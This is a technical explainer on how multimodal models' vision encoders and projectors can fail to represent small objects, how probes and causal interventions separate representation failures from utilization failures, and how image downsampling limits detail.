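# When a multimodal model never represents an object: failures of vision encoders and projectors

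## How an image reaches the language model

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images along with text, so a user can upload a photograph, ask a question about it and get a written answer. The language model computes only with vectors, which are lists of up to several thousand numbers, so in the usual design two components first convert the photograph into vectors. The vision encoder is a neural network that outputs one vector for each patch of the image, a small square often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The projector, which some papers call a connector, maps those vectors into the language model's input space and often merges several into one.

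The language model has access to the photograph only through these vectors. If they contain no information about a small object, the model's answer about it can depend only on the rest of the scene and on what such scenes usually contain. The model can give the same wrong answer when the information is there but the later layers fail to use it, so the answer alone does not distinguish these failures. Experiments that do distinguish them examine the model's internals at particular points between pixels and text, so the details of the route matter.

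### From pixels to patch features

Software first resizes the image, by rules that differ from vendor to vendor. If a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel photograph of a harbour contains a red warning sign 80 pixels square, resizing the photograph to 512 × 512 shrinks the sign to 20 pixels square.

The encoder is usually a vision transformer, or ViT. As *MobileVLM* (2023) outlines, it first cuts the image into patches of equal size, applies a linear map to each, and adds information about position. With 16-pixel patches, 32 fit along each side, for a total of 1,024. The sign touches four to nine of them, depending on where it falls on the grid.

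Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, and a learned matrix turns these into the patch's starting vector. In the encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, each vector has 1,152 numbers, according to *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). This is more than the 768 pixel values, so the vector's size does not force the encoder to drop any information at this step, though how much the later layers keep depends on training.

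The matrix gives a plain red patch in the top left corner the same vector as one in the bottom right, so the encoder has to add position information. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes two ways its encoder does this. It adds to each patch a learned vector for its place in the grid, interpolating between the learned vectors when the image has an unfamiliar size. It also uses two-dimensional rotary embedding, which rotates the vectors inside the attention step by angles that depend on the patch's row and column.

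Attention is the step that lets patches exchange information. From each patch's vector the layer computes three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. For patch i it then scores every patch j by

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the query vector, and adds the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j to patch i's own vector. A small network then processes each vector separately, and the next layer starts over. With 1,024 patches each attention step weighs 1,024 × 1,024 pairs, a little over a million. The encoder of Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI, repeats the cycle through 27 layers, as *GroundAnything* (2026), whose models reuse that encoder, specifies. Some encoders save computation by confining much of the attention to local neighbourhoods. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes such an encoder, taken over from Qwen2.5-VL.

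The encoder outputs one vector per patch, called a patch feature, which makes 1,024 for the harbour photograph. This number depends only on the image size and the patch size. A table in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) lists encoders with very different training (DINO, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP 2), and all of them produce 1,024 patch features at 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches. After many rounds of attention, a patch feature no longer describes only its own patch. The feature at the sign's position also carries information from the rest of the harbour, and information about the sign may be in features some distance away.

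Many encoders also produce a single vector for the whole image. The older method appends a classification token, an extra vector that corresponds to no patch, and uses its final state as the summary. Other encoders pool the patch features into one vector. Most multimodal models use the full grid of patch vectors instead of this single vector. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a report on a small model for cybersecurity, describes keeping all 27 × 27 = 729 patch vectors from a SigLIP encoder, without pooling, because text in security screenshots is spread over the whole frame. If an experiment finds no trace of the warning sign in the single vector, the patch features may still contain it.

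### What the encoder's training rewards

The best-known way to train a vision encoder is contrastive training on images and their captions. CLIP is the standard example, and SigLIP and SigLIP 2 belong to the same family. The encoder processes a batch of captioned images, and the loss, which is computed from similarity scores, falls when each image's pooled vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from the others. The encoder therefore learns features that help match images to captions, and an object that no caption mentions, such as a warning sign, has little effect on what it learns. Developers of multimodal models favour these encoders because their features already correspond to text, which makes them easier to connect to a language model (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models*).

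DINO and its successors train on images alone. Roughly, the encoder learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, so captions don't determine which features it learns. Jin and colleagues describe a model called Cobra that runs DINOv2 and SigLIP side by side, on the reasoning that DINOv2 supplies low-level spatial features and SigLIP supplies meaning. DINO-type encoders have been harder to connect to a language model when used alone. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares DINOv3 with an encoder already aligned to language, both with 300 million parameters. DINOv3 converged slowly in the multimodal setting despite its strength on pure vision tasks, and the report concludes that language alignment remains a prerequisite for efficient training. This finding concerns training efficiency and doesn't establish which encoder holds more fine detail.

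The third recipe trains the encoder together with a language model. The system predicts the next piece of text, and the error signal travels back through the projector into the encoder. The Qwen-VL line does this after an initial contrastive stage. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the Qwen2.5-VL encoder trains first on a CLIP-style objective and then jointly with the merger and the language model. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot started from SigLIP weights and continued with only a captioning loss, dropping the contrastive term that an earlier model had used (Kimi Team, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). The text targets included web alt text, synthetic captions, box coordinates and transcribed writing. The *Kimi K3* model card lists an encoder of 401 million parameters. According to a second-hand summary by the newsletter arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, that encoder was trained from scratch by next-token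 prediction.

This recipe rewards whatever helps predict the text, so what the system learns to preserve from an image depends heavily on the text. To predict the coordinates of a box around the sign, the system needs the sign's position. It needs much less to predict a loose caption. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a group of people holding a large flag, which provides little incentive to preserve the flag's colour or the exact number of people. The paper's argument concerns the layers of the language model, but it also applies to an encoder trained on the same loss.

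### The projector and the visual tokens

The projector outputs vectors called visual tokens, which have the same length as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of words. The simplest projector is a single linear map, which HyperCLOVA X 32B Think uses. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) is more common. It consists of two or so linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. *LightOnOCR* (2026) presents a compact document-reading model that uses a two-layer MLP. The simplest MLP projectors map each patch feature separately, so 1,024 patch features become 1,024 visual tokens.

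Giving the language model one token per patch takes a lot of computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Many projectors therefore merge neighbouring patches. Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer MLP to compress each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one visual token. For the harbour photograph, this leaves 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, and attention computes a sixteenth as many image-to-image pairs. The sign, at 20 pixels wide, is now narrower than the area one token covers, and may fall inside a single token's area or straddle as many as four.

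The merging projector in *GroundAnything* joins four neighbouring patch features of 1,024 numbers each into one list of 4,096. A linear map turns this list into another 4,096 numbers, a nonlinear function follows, and a second linear map reduces the result to 2,560 numbers, the width of that language model. Google's Gemma 3 merges patch features more simply. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder produces a 64 × 64 grid of patch features from an 896 × 896 pixel image, and plain averaging reduces the grid to 16 × 16 before a linear projection.

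| Design | Image (pixels) | Patch side (pixels) | Patch features | Visual tokens | Pixels per token side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 14 | 576 | 576 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL | 512 × 512 | 16 | 1,024 | 256 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 14 | 4,096 | 256 | 56 |

Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL both produce 256 tokens here, so they divide the picture equally finely. Gemma 3 starts from an image with three times as many pixels, so each of its tokens covers three times as many pixels.

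Other projectors use learned queries. The Q-Former, which Jin and colleagues trace to the model BLIP-2, is a small transformer with a fixed number of trainable query vectors. Each query attends to all the patch features and produces a weighted mixture of them, which becomes a visual token. The Perceiver Resampler in the model Flamingo works similarly. The number of tokens therefore equals the number of queries, however many patches there are, and no token corresponds to a fixed square of the image. The first Qwen-VL had such a projector, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, but its successors replaced it with the MLP merger. The field has moved the same way, and Yoon and colleagues note that linear layers have lately dominated because they are simple and perform well.

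The language model receives the visual tokens and the embedded question as one sequence. With 256 visual tokens, a 20-token question about the harbour gives a sequence of 276 vectors. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the visual tokens, the question and the answer so far. In designs with a linear or MLP projector, the encoder and projector do not receive the question, so they compute the same 256 tokens whether the user asks about the weather or about the sign.

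Some models send image features to the language model by a second route. Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate depths of the encoder, passes them through separate mergers and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. This technique is called DeepStack, but the original version worked differently. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the later entries originally carried crops at twice the sampling density, while in Qwen3-VL they share the grid and token count of the main input. Qwen3-VL thus gains features from other encoder depths, but no additional pixels. The STEP3-VL-10B developers also tried DeepStack and found that it sped up training but brought no meaningful gain on their benchmarks. The second route matters when looking for a lost object, because the language model in a system like Qwen3-VL receives image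 features beyond the tokens at its input.

### Which parts train, and when

After the encoder has been trained, the rest of the model is usually trained in two stages. As Yoon and colleagues describe it, the first stage trains only the projector, and the second trains the projector and language model together, with the encoder frozen in both. Both stages use the same loss, computed only on text. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many studies use as their baseline, uses 558,000 image–text pairs in the first stage and 665,000 instruction examples in the second, according to *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026).

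Larger open models depart from this in different ways. Qwen3-VL trains the merger alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trains all three parts on roughly two trillion more. Kimi K2.5 first trains the encoder with a smaller language model, then briefly trains the projector alone, and finally trains the encoder and language model together on about 15 trillion tokens. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think keeps its encoder unfrozen throughout. By contrast, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) states that the Gemma 4 encoders, which use 16-pixel patches, stay frozen during pre-training. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes experiments that train only an MLP projector between a frozen encoder and a frozen text-only language model, such as GLM-5.2.

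A frozen encoder limits the visual information available to the rest of the model. If it learned to discard small signs during its original training, later training on questions about signs will not restore them to the patch features. An unfrozen encoder can still learn to represent them if predicting the training text requires that information.

Such details are public only for some models. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture, although the Gemini API sets the number of visual tokens per image (280, 560 or 1,120, depending on the resolution level). Zhang and colleagues could test models of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 series only by their answers, so they had to use the open models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 to examine an encoder directly.

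### Models without a separate encoder

A few models have no vision encoder. Fuyu-8B, EVE and SOLO were early examples. In 2026 Google released Gemma 4 12B, the one encoder-free member of its family, and Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling. Gemma 4 12B takes squares of 48 × 48 pixels, multiplies the 6,912 colour values of each by one large matrix and adds position information. The result goes straight into the language model as a visual token of 3,840 numbers. Inkling uses 40-pixel squares and a four-layer MLP. These models still have patches and visual tokens, but no patch features in between. Gemma's squares are large enough that its linear map, from 6,912 numbers to 3,840, has to discard some differences between patches, though natural images are redundant enough that the discarded differences may seldom matter.

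*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a model has no separate encoder, its early layers learn to act as one. The researchers gave 797 photographs to Gemma 4 12B, each preceded by a blank, matching or mismatched caption, and compared the image vectors layer by layer. Up to layer 12 of 48, the vectors were almost identical whatever the caption, and after that they diverged quickly. In a second experiment, on 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a sound recording, the researchers processed text, image and audio separately through the early layers before joining them. Accuracy matched that of the normal joint processing. On standard encoder benchmarks, the early layers were competitive at some tasks but fell short at others, even against encoders with far fewer parameters.

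## What it means to represent an object, and what a probe can show

Suppose a user asks about the red warning sign in the harbour photograph and the model replies that there is no sign. To locate the fault, a researcher has to find out whether the model represents the sign, and the word "represents" covers at least four different claims:

- The vectors contain information about the sign, meaning that they differ in some systematic way between photographs with the sign and photographs without it.
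- A simple reader, such as a small classifier, can extract that information.
- The language model can extract it with the layers it has.
- The language model's answer depends on it.

If the answer depends on the information, then the language model can extract it, and if anything can extract it, the vectors contain it. But a simple classifier trained on thousands of photographs of signs may find a pattern that the language model never learned to use, and the language model's many layers may extract a pattern that a simple classifier can't. Most experiments establish only one of the four claims, and people can easily mistake the result for evidence of another.

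An error is a representation failure if the vectors lack the evidence needed for the right answer, and a utilization failure if they contain that evidence but it does not determine the answer. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) expresses this distinction with a hidden variable φ, which equals 1 when the vectors contain enough to support the right answer and 0 otherwise. The share of errors that are utilization failures is then P(φ = 1 | error). Nobody can observe φ, so researchers use a probe's output in its place, and the paper derives bounds on the true share that allow for the probe's mistakes.

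Both definitions must specify where in the model they apply. The sign may be present in the patch features but missing from the visual tokens, so a researcher who reports a representation failure should say which vectors lack the object.

### Information that is present but unusable

Mutual information gives an exact meaning to the claim that vectors contain information. Let X be the vectors and let Y record whether the sign is in the photograph. Then

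I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader who has X. If half the photographs contain the sign, H(Y) is 1 bit. Vectors that settle the matter carry 1 bit about the sign, and vectors unrelated to it carry none. Context counts too: vectors that describe only the quay carry some information about the sign if signs are common on quays.

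The data-processing inequality states that applying a function t to X cannot add information about Y: I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Resizing, the encoder and the projector each compute a function of their input, so none of them can increase the information about the sign. If resizing has erased the sign, no encoder can recover it from the resized image.

The trouble with mutual information is the ideal reader. Suppose someone encrypts the harbour photograph with RSA, a standard cipher, before giving it to the model. Because decryption is possible in principle, the encrypted file has exactly as much mutual information with the sign as the photograph had. To any practical reader it looks like noise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same point with encrypted text, and propose a measure that depends on who is reading. They fix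 a family V of predictors that the reader may use, for instance all linear classifiers, and define

H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[X](Y)],

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true value of Y after receiving X, inf selects the best predictor in the family, and ∅ means that the predictor receives no input. The difference, called V-information, is how many bits the input takes off the best predictor's loss. If the sign is in half the photographs, a predictor without input assigns probability 0.5 and has a loss of 1 bit per photograph. If the best linear classifier always assigns 0.9 to the truth, its loss is about 0.15 bits, so the vectors contain about 0.85 bits that a linear classifier can use. For the encrypted photograph, the figure is close to zero.

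When V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Three of the four claims can therefore be stated as V-information with different choices of V: all functions for what the vectors contain, small classifiers for what a simple reader can extract, and the computations of the later layers for what the language model can extract. The remaining claim, that the answer depends on the information, is different because it concerns what would happen if the information changed.

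Unlike mutual information, V-information can rise with processing. Suppose a layer encodes the sign in two numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the sign is present exactly when they differ. The best-fitting linear classifier assigns probability 0.5 every time, so its V-information is zero. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is −1 when the sign is present and +1 otherwise, so a linear classifier can detect the sign perfectly. The second layer added no Shannon information, but it put the existing information in a form that a linear classifier can use. For the same reason, a probe can score higher on a late layer than on an early one, and higher on an encoder's features than on raw pixels.

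A drop in probe accuracy is just as ambiguous, since a layer may have discarded the information or put it in a form that the probe cannot read. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes out the V-information formula for features before and after a projector and estimates both quantities with linear probes, so it measures the loss of information that a linear probe can extract. Restricting the family of probes also makes estimation easier. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of numbers, but Xu and colleagues prove that V-information can be estimated from a finite sample, with a known margin of error, if the family is simple enough.

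### Three ways to read the vectors

To build a linear probe for the sign, researchers collect labelled photographs with and without it, run them through the frozen encoder and save the vectors. Because the probe takes a single vector, they reduce each photograph's 1,024 patch features to one, often by averaging. They then fit weights w and a number b so that σ(w·x + b) is close to 1 for photographs with the sign and close to 0 for the others, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With vectors of 1,152 numbers, the probe has 1,153 parameters. They measure its accuracy on photographs left out of the fitting.

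In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) built such probes for the vision encoders of six models. Zhang blurred the region a question was about in each of 83 images and trained the probes to tell blurred images from clean ones. The probes were correct on 72 to 79% of held-out cases, while the models' most likely answer token changed on only 2 to 11% of the images. This contrast is only suggestive, because Zhang had selected the 83 images on the basis that one of the six models, Qwen3-VL-8B, barely reacted to the blur on them. A probe can also detect blur without detecting what the blur removed.

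A convolutional probe keeps the position information that averaging discards. It slides a small window over the grid of patch features and multiplies the features in the window by the same learned weights at every position. Zhang and colleagues used a shallow probe of this kind in *Grid2Matrix*, where a model must transcribe a grid of coloured cells into numbers. They froze the encoder, took its features before the projector merged them, and trained the probe to output the colour of every cell. For both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, the probe recovered 100% of the cells in 32 × 32 grids of three colours. Qwen3-VL-8B itself transcribed only 35% of cells correctly even in 12 × 12 grids, where chance was 33%.

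This is strong evidence that the patch features contain the colours and that a simple probe can extract them, but it does not isolate the fault. The probe was trained on exactly this task and outputs all cells at once. The language model had no such training, received the features through the projector, and had to write 144 numbers in order without losing its place.

The logit lens in its plain form needs no training. A language model's output layer is a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and it converts the last hidden vector into a score for every candidate next token. To apply the lens, a researcher takes a visual token's vector at an intermediate layer, multiplies it by this matrix and ranks the vocabulary by score. If "red" and "sign" rank near the top for the visual tokens that cover a sign in the image, their vectors probably encode a red sign.

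Veikherman and colleagues build a probe from the ranks. For a question about colour, they record the fraction of competing colour words that rank below the right one. If "red" ranks above seven of its eight competitors, the score is 7/8, even if hundreds of unrelated words rank higher. At each layer, they combine the scores of the tokens inside a box around the object, then fit a small logistic regression to the combined scores from all layers. In the models they test, the visual tokens come before the question and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the question's wording cannot affect the visual tokens' vectors.

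A logit-lens reading can miss information for two reasons. Training fits the output layer to the final layer's vectors, but earlier layers may encode the same fact differently. The lens's output is also limited to words, which can describe a colour more easily than the exact outline of a crack.

### When a probe misses what is there

A low score shows only that probes like the one used cannot recover the information. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) shows how much probes can differ on the same vectors. The researchers drew a 14-pixel target shape among 10 to 50 other shapes on a 384 × 384 canvas. Probes had to identify the target's colour and shape, from six possible combinations, using the frozen features of a SigLIP encoder. The researchers scored pairs of images that differed in the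 target, which puts chance at 2.8%.

Probes on a single vector for the whole image, either the average of the patch features or the encoder's own summary, reached at most 3.5% accuracy. A probe that learned how to weight the patches before pooling them reached 93.5%. When the researchers supplied the target's location, accuracy was 99.3%. The single-vector probes were nearly perfect when the target appeared alone, so clutter caused their failures.

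The arithmetic of averaging accounts for much of this. If changing the object alters the features of M patches out of N, by Δx on average, then the mean over all patches changes by

Δz ≈ (M/N) Δx.

When a sign touches four of 1,024 patches, the averaged vector moves by 1/256 of the change in the sign's own features, and every other object on the quay adds its own variation. On the synthetic images, variation in irrelevant shapes had 7 to 15 times as much effect as changing the target in the single vectors, but about 0.3 times as much in the weighted pool.

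The same team also tested photographs, asking for the colours of two objects of the same kind in one image and counting a pair as correct only if both answers were right. The single vectors reached about 4%, the question-guided pool 17%, and the probe given the location 33%. Weighting helps here too, but two thirds of the pairs fail even with the location, and we can't tell from this result alone whether the encoder, the probe or the image labels are at fault.

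A probe that receives the object's location has an advantage over the language model, which must find the object itself. Zhaoning Zhang (2026) measures this advantage in *Seen but Unsaid*. The task is to match a shape in one image to its exact copy in another, with four options. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 41% correctly. A readout that compares features at the marked locations scores 100%, but the two shapes are pixel-identical, so it already scores 100% at the encoder's output. A probe restricted to the position from which the model produces its answer scores 64%. The 23-point gap between this probe and the model is therefore the fair estimate of what the model fails to report. It falls to 21 points after correcting the model's output for a bias toward certain answer letters.

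### When a probe finds something else

A probe can also score highly when the encoder doesn't represent the object. Offices with a desk and a monitor usually have a keyboard, so a probe trained to detect keyboards may detect desks instead. Restricting the probe to the patches where the keyboard lies doesn't prevent this, because attention has spread information about the desk to those patches too.

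The direct check is to remove the object and leave everything else in place. Suppose 500 of 1,000 office photographs contain a computer mouse that is small in the frame. A probe outputs "mouse" for 425 of these and "no mouse" for 425 of the other 500, an accuracy of 85%. A researcher then replaces the mouse with desk surface in the photographs that have one and runs the same probe again. The correct output for all 500 edited photographs is "no mouse".

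| What the probe picks up (invented numbers) | "Mouse" before painting out | "Mouse" after painting out | Accuracy on the painted images | Accuracy on originals and painted images together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the desk | 425 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 20% | 52.5% |
| Desk and mouse | 425 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% | 67.5% |
| Mostly the mouse | 425 of 500 | 90 of 500 | 82% | 83.5% |

All three probes scored 85% on the original set. The desk probe's 52.5% does not prove that the vectors lack information about the mouse, because the desk was an easy clue and training did not require the probe to learn a harder one. The researcher can test this by training a new probe on the pairs, where the desk no longer helps. If a new probe that can select patches also stays at 50%, but succeeds with a larger mouse, that is strong evidence of a representation failure.

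Painting over the mouse leaves traces, and the new probe could learn to detect those instead of the mouse. One remedy is to paint over a bare patch of desk in the originals too, so that both images in a pair are edited. Michalkiewicz and colleagues avoid the problem by using synthetic images. They swap the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which leaves the positions and the overall count of colours and shapes unchanged.

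Probes can also succeed by matching test items to items in their training set. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, a 2026 paper, tests whether features encode an object's typical colour. A probe trained on some bananas could identify another banana and output "yellow", the label it had learned for bananas. The experimenters therefore split 708 object classes into five groups and tested the probe only on classes absent from its training. Likewise, in tests with edited images, both versions of a photograph must be in the training set or both in the test set, as they are in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*.

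A powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself, using the vectors only to identify each item. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this and applied it to vectors from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same across sentences. The vectors can't encode these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

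A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A multilayer probe scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the vectors. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 numbers to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points. The control can also change a comparison between layers. Probing ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than probing its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4 points).

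*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique, accepts the need for a baseline but objects to this one. Fixed random labels create an unnatural task that is best solved by memorising, and a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always gets the same label. Work on images often uses a plainer baseline and shuffles the labels. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests 14 frozen encoders this way, retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and marking a real score only if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. Shuffling shows what a probe can score from chance and uneven label counts. It can't show whether the probe relies on the desk, because shuffling also breaks the link between desk and label.

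### Replacing the whole image

Probes on the language model's later layers face a further problem because the vectors there mix information from the image and the question. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object lies relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. For questions about above and below, a linear probe at the answer position identified the correct direction with 94% accuracy, compared with 63% when the labels were shuffled. The model answered only 58.5% of these questions correctly. When they amplified the corresponding signal inside the model, its accuracy rose to 79%, while its accuracy on left and right barely changed. The model seems to have encoded the direction but failed to use it.

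With a grey rectangle in place of the image, accuracy was 59.6%, practically the same as with the image, and amplification raised it by 19 points, compared with 21 before. The intervention therefore acted on a habit of answering "above" that does not depend on the image. Black images, noise, scrambled patches and a real photograph from another question gave the same result. The substituted photograph matters most, because a grey rectangle is unlike the model's ordinary inputs and could itself disturb the model.

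The experiment shows convincingly that the answers do not depend on the image, but it is less clear what information the probe used. Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's 94% accuracy to the habit of answering "above", but a constant answer could score at most 69% on these questions. The probe must have used something that varies between questions, perhaps the names of the objects (lamps tend to be above tables) or image information that did not affect the answer. Running the probe on vectors from blank images would help separate these explanations. Zhaoning Zhang ran this check for the matching task, where the probe's accuracy fell to 31.5% or less with both images grey, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

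The results differed for the other two directions. Left–right accuracy dropped from 82% to 49% without the image, as expected if the model was using the image. For front and back, the model scored 31% with the image and 45% without it, so the image made wrong answers more likely. The same pattern across the three directions appeared in most of the fourteen models tested.

A blank image tests whether the model's answer depends on the image at all. Testing whether it depends on the sign requires removing only the sign. A blank image also removes the quay, so a model that infers signs from quays would change its answer too.

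### Altering the vectors

Editing the image changes every vector downstream. For a more local causal test, a researcher can change chosen vectors inside the model and check whether the answer changes. If u is the direction a probe uses, scaled to length 1, the researcher can remove it from a hidden vector h by computing h − (h·u)u, or strengthen it by adding a positive multiple of u. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two photographs, one with the sign and one without, and copies selected vectors from one run into the other. If the answer changes from "no sign" to "sign", the copied vectors were enough to change it.

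Such a test needs two controls. Random directions of equal size show how much any disturbance would change the answer, and a direction that should work shows whether the chosen place can affect the output at all. In *Seen but Unsaid*, which uses both, Zhaoning Zhang removed the probe's directions at the answer position, or amplified them two- and fourfold. Accuracy moved by at most 0.2 points, no more than with random directions. Adding the output direction of another answer letter switched the answer on 2.8 to 3.8% of the synthetic items, while random directions switched at most 0.4%. The layer could therefore affect the answer, though only weakly, but the answer did not depend on the signal the probe found.

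The same edits also had no effect on a second task, matching points between photographs, which Qwen3-VL-8B got right 77% of the time. The model clearly used information about the match, so it must have represented that information in some other way. A null result for one direction in one layer therefore cannot show that the model does not use information about the object. A positive result is also limited, because an edit can raise accuracy by strengthening a bias unrelated to the image, as the grey-image experiment shows.

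*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) found that middle layers in three models encoded correct answers that the models did not give, but patching those layers did not make the models output them. The only causal effect came from a single attention head in InternVL3, and that head did not carry the encoded answer. This null result covers standard patching of whole layers and single heads. A finer method that flipped at least 15% of answers at the encoding layer would reopen the question.

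## Detail erased before the encoder sees it

The sign in the harbour photograph can disappear before any neural network runs. Every commercial service limits the size of the images it passes to its models, and it either rejects or shrinks a photograph that exceeds the limit. The user may not notice when the service shrinks a photograph and the model answers from the smaller version.

### Tokens per side

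Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, describe the loss with a number that anyone can calculate before sending an image. Treat an object w pixels wide and h pixels high as a square of side m = √(wh). Let s be the scale factor, the number of pixels the model receives per original pixel along one side, after every resize by the user's own software and by the service. If each visual token covers t × t of the received pixels, the object's side length in tokens is

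S = ms/t.

The harbour sign is 80 pixels wide. Resizing the image multiplies this width by 512/2,048 = 0.25, and each token covers a patch 32 pixels wide, so the sign spans S = 80 × 0.25 / 32 = 0.625 of a token's width.

A limit on tokens puts a ceiling on S. An image of W × H original pixels arrives as Ws × Hs pixels and occupies (Ws/t) × (Hs/t) tokens. If the service allows N tokens, then

WH(s/t)² ≤ N, so s/t ≤ √(N/(WH)), and therefore S ≤ m√(N/(WH)).

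Squaring the last inequality gives S² ≤ N × m²/(WH), so an object that fills a given fraction of the picture gets at most that fraction of the tokens, no matter how much the question depends on it.

Shi and colleagues calculate this for an architectural drawing 11,236 pixels wide and 7,698 high, which contains 23 copies of a symbol about 74 pixels across. If the interface allows 2,500 tokens of 32 × 32 pixels, the drawing has to shrink to about 1,930 pixels wide. Each symbol is then about 13 pixels across, or 0.40 of a token. The ceiling formula gives the same result: 74 × √(2,500 / (11,236 × 7,698)) = 0.40.

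Solving the formula for N gives the number of tokens that a larger S requires. The whole drawing at S = 1.5 takes at least WH × 1.5²/m² tokens, a little over 35,000, or 14 times the token limit. Because the number of tokens grows with the square of S, doubling the limit raises the maximum S by only 41%.

### Why the detail does not come back

Shrinking an image replaces each block of original pixels with one pixel of their average colour. In the large drawing, each pixel in the shrunken version stands for about 34 original ones. If one symbol has a thin black line on the left of a block and another has the same line on the right, both blocks average to the same grey, so the two symbols can reach the encoder as identical pixels.

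People sometimes try to help a model by enlarging an image or drawing a grid or numbered marks over it. Shi and colleagues prove that neither step adds Shannon information about the objects if it starts from the shrunken image. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because both steps use only the pixels left after shrinking. Software that enlarges the 13-pixel symbol back to 74 pixels fills the gaps with averages of neighbouring pixels, so the two symbols, which had different lines before shrinking, remain identical.

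Cropping the original file adds detail because the original still contains it. A 1,000 × 1,000 pixel region cut from the full-size drawing fits within 2,500 tokens without shrinking, so the symbol keeps all 74 of its pixels and S is 74/32 = 2.3.

The proof does not rule out some workarounds. A program could locate the symbols in the full-size drawing and draw a thick circle around each. The circles would remain visible after shrinking and add information about the symbols' positions. Enlarging a shrunken image can also make more of its information usable, because the object then spans more tokens, but only if the pixels still distinguish the object from its look-alikes.

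### How many tokens a model needs

The interface sets the maximum S, but how much S is enough depends on the model. Shi and colleagues sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models, using architectural drawings, floor plans, photographs and synthetic images. In each request, the model received an image and an example of the target symbol, and had to return the centre of every copy. A returned point counted as a hit if it lay within half a symbol's width of a true centre. Recall is the share of symbols the model found.

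To isolate the effect of S, they used synthetic images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each with eight targets and eight look-alikes between 8 and 64 pixels across. Recall rose gradually with S. The value of S at which a model found half the targets ranged from below 0.3 for the best models to 1.28 for the worst. With 32-pixel tokens, these values correspond to objects less than 10 pixels wide and 41 pixels wide. They used only six images at each size, so the values for single models are rough, but a fourfold spread is too large to be due to the small sample.

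A small S can cause a model to miss an object in two ways. The object may have too few pixels, or it may have enough pixels but share a token with too much other content. The synthetic images combine the two problems because the researchers made the small targets by shrinking larger templates. One of their tests separates the problems by using Gemini 3.8, a Google model that lets the user choose the number of tokens while the uploaded image stays the same. For 8-pixel targets, recall was 0.44, 0.54 and 0.71 at three increasing token settings. If the model received the same pixels each time, coarse tokens caused the entire difference, and resizing did not erase the missed symbols.

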